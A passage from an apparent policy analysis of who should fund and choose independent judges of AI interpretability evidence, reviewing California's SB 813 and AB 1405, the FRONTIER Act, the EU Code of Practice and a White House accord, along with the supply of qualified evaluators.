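| Levy-funded pool | Contributing companies, especially if they can leave | No more than the panel itself |
| Public funding | Ministers and legislators | No more than the panel itself |
| Draw from a roster | Whoever controls the roster | About 33 for a panel of three |
| One judge from each side and a drawn chair | Each side, over its own judge | Two, plus a list of about 14 for the chair |
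| Licensed IVOs that developers choose | The developer, as a client | About 12 full time, for four IVOs with three specialists each |

The first two arrangements determine who pays and the others mainly determine who chooses the judges, so a body can combine them. For the next few years, the best combination is probably a levy and a panel whose chair is drawn from the roster, because it needs only one fully neutral specialist per case. The body could move to drawing all three judges once its roster reaches about 30.

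### What laws and agreements require in December 2026

California has gone furthest towards creating IVOs. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January. Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for IVOs, including appropriate expertise. An earlier version that the California State Assembly analysed covered checking whether a model complied with state law and assessing it against an advanced safety standard. Under definitions like these, an IVO would have to consider interpretability evidence only if a law or standard called for it.

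A much earlier version of the bill, from March 2025, would have protected developers from civil liability for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This protection would have given certificates the kind of legal value that credit ratings had, and given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

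AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a state registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The March 2026 version also prohibited conflicts of interest and provided for misconduct reports, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. These rules could exclude a judge with an obvious conflict of interest, but Northfield could still choose its favourite from the registry.

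The federal FRONTIER Act would also use IVOs. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, and Fathom helped draft it. If it passes, its value in a dispute like Northfield's will depend on whether the safety criteria include internal evidence and on who chooses the IVO.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside judge. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to another already known to be safe enough or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

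The Code's example methods are mostly tests of behaviour, such as benchmarks and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The Code allows interpretability evidence but does not require it. It also requires evaluators to be independent but lets the developer appoint them, even though that choice is the biggest threat to their independence.

The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary one-page document, is weaker still. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. CNBC notes that it is still unclear who will fund the evaluators, how much access they'll have and whom they'll report to.

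| Measure | Must a developer accept an outside judge? | Interpretability evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | No | Only if a law or standard calls for it | State sets requirements for IVOs |
| AB 1405 | No | Not its subject | Standards for registered auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the licensing rules |
| EU Code | Yes, if it has signed, with exceptions | Allowed | Required, but the company appoints |
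| White House accord | No | Access left open | Encouraged, with funding left open |

None of these five measures would give Northfield a judge it hadn't chosen. The European Commission could appoint one as an expert under the AI Act, but probably only after Northfield had released the model.

### Whether mandates would outrun the supply

A stricter law might require more judges than exist. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for a related reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would lead to questionable audits and distrust. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but they are right about the shortage.

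The amount of judging work depends on what a law requires. Suppose it required a panel of three to spend two months on the interpretability evidence for every major model, and five developers each released four such models a year. The panels would need 120 person-months a year, or ten people working full time. If the law covered only disputed findings, and there were two a year, the panels would need 12 person-months split among six people, which existing judges could probably manage.

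Supporters of a mandate reply that steady demand creates supply, and the wider field offers some evidence. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in funding, CNBC reports. But interpretability judges need years of practice, and a researcher is unlikely to spend years preparing for work that might disappear after the next election. A law that set a start date two or three years ahead and paid for retainers in the meantime would give people a reason to start training.

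The EU Code's exception for failed searches sensibly avoids forcing companies to hire bad evaluators. But it also weakens demand for evaluators, and it lets a company that would rather not find one run the search. A fund or public body should run the search instead, and publish how many people it approached and why they declined.

Gujarat's experience supports both sides. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered its reformed system but didn't adopt it, which 3ie attributes partly to their lack of existing auditors. Yet Gujarat had no audit system either before the court's order in 1996, and the order led to dozens of audit firms within 13 years. Because the plants chose and paid the auditors, these firms supplied cheap reports that described the plants as clean. The state didn't change who chose the auditors until 2015.
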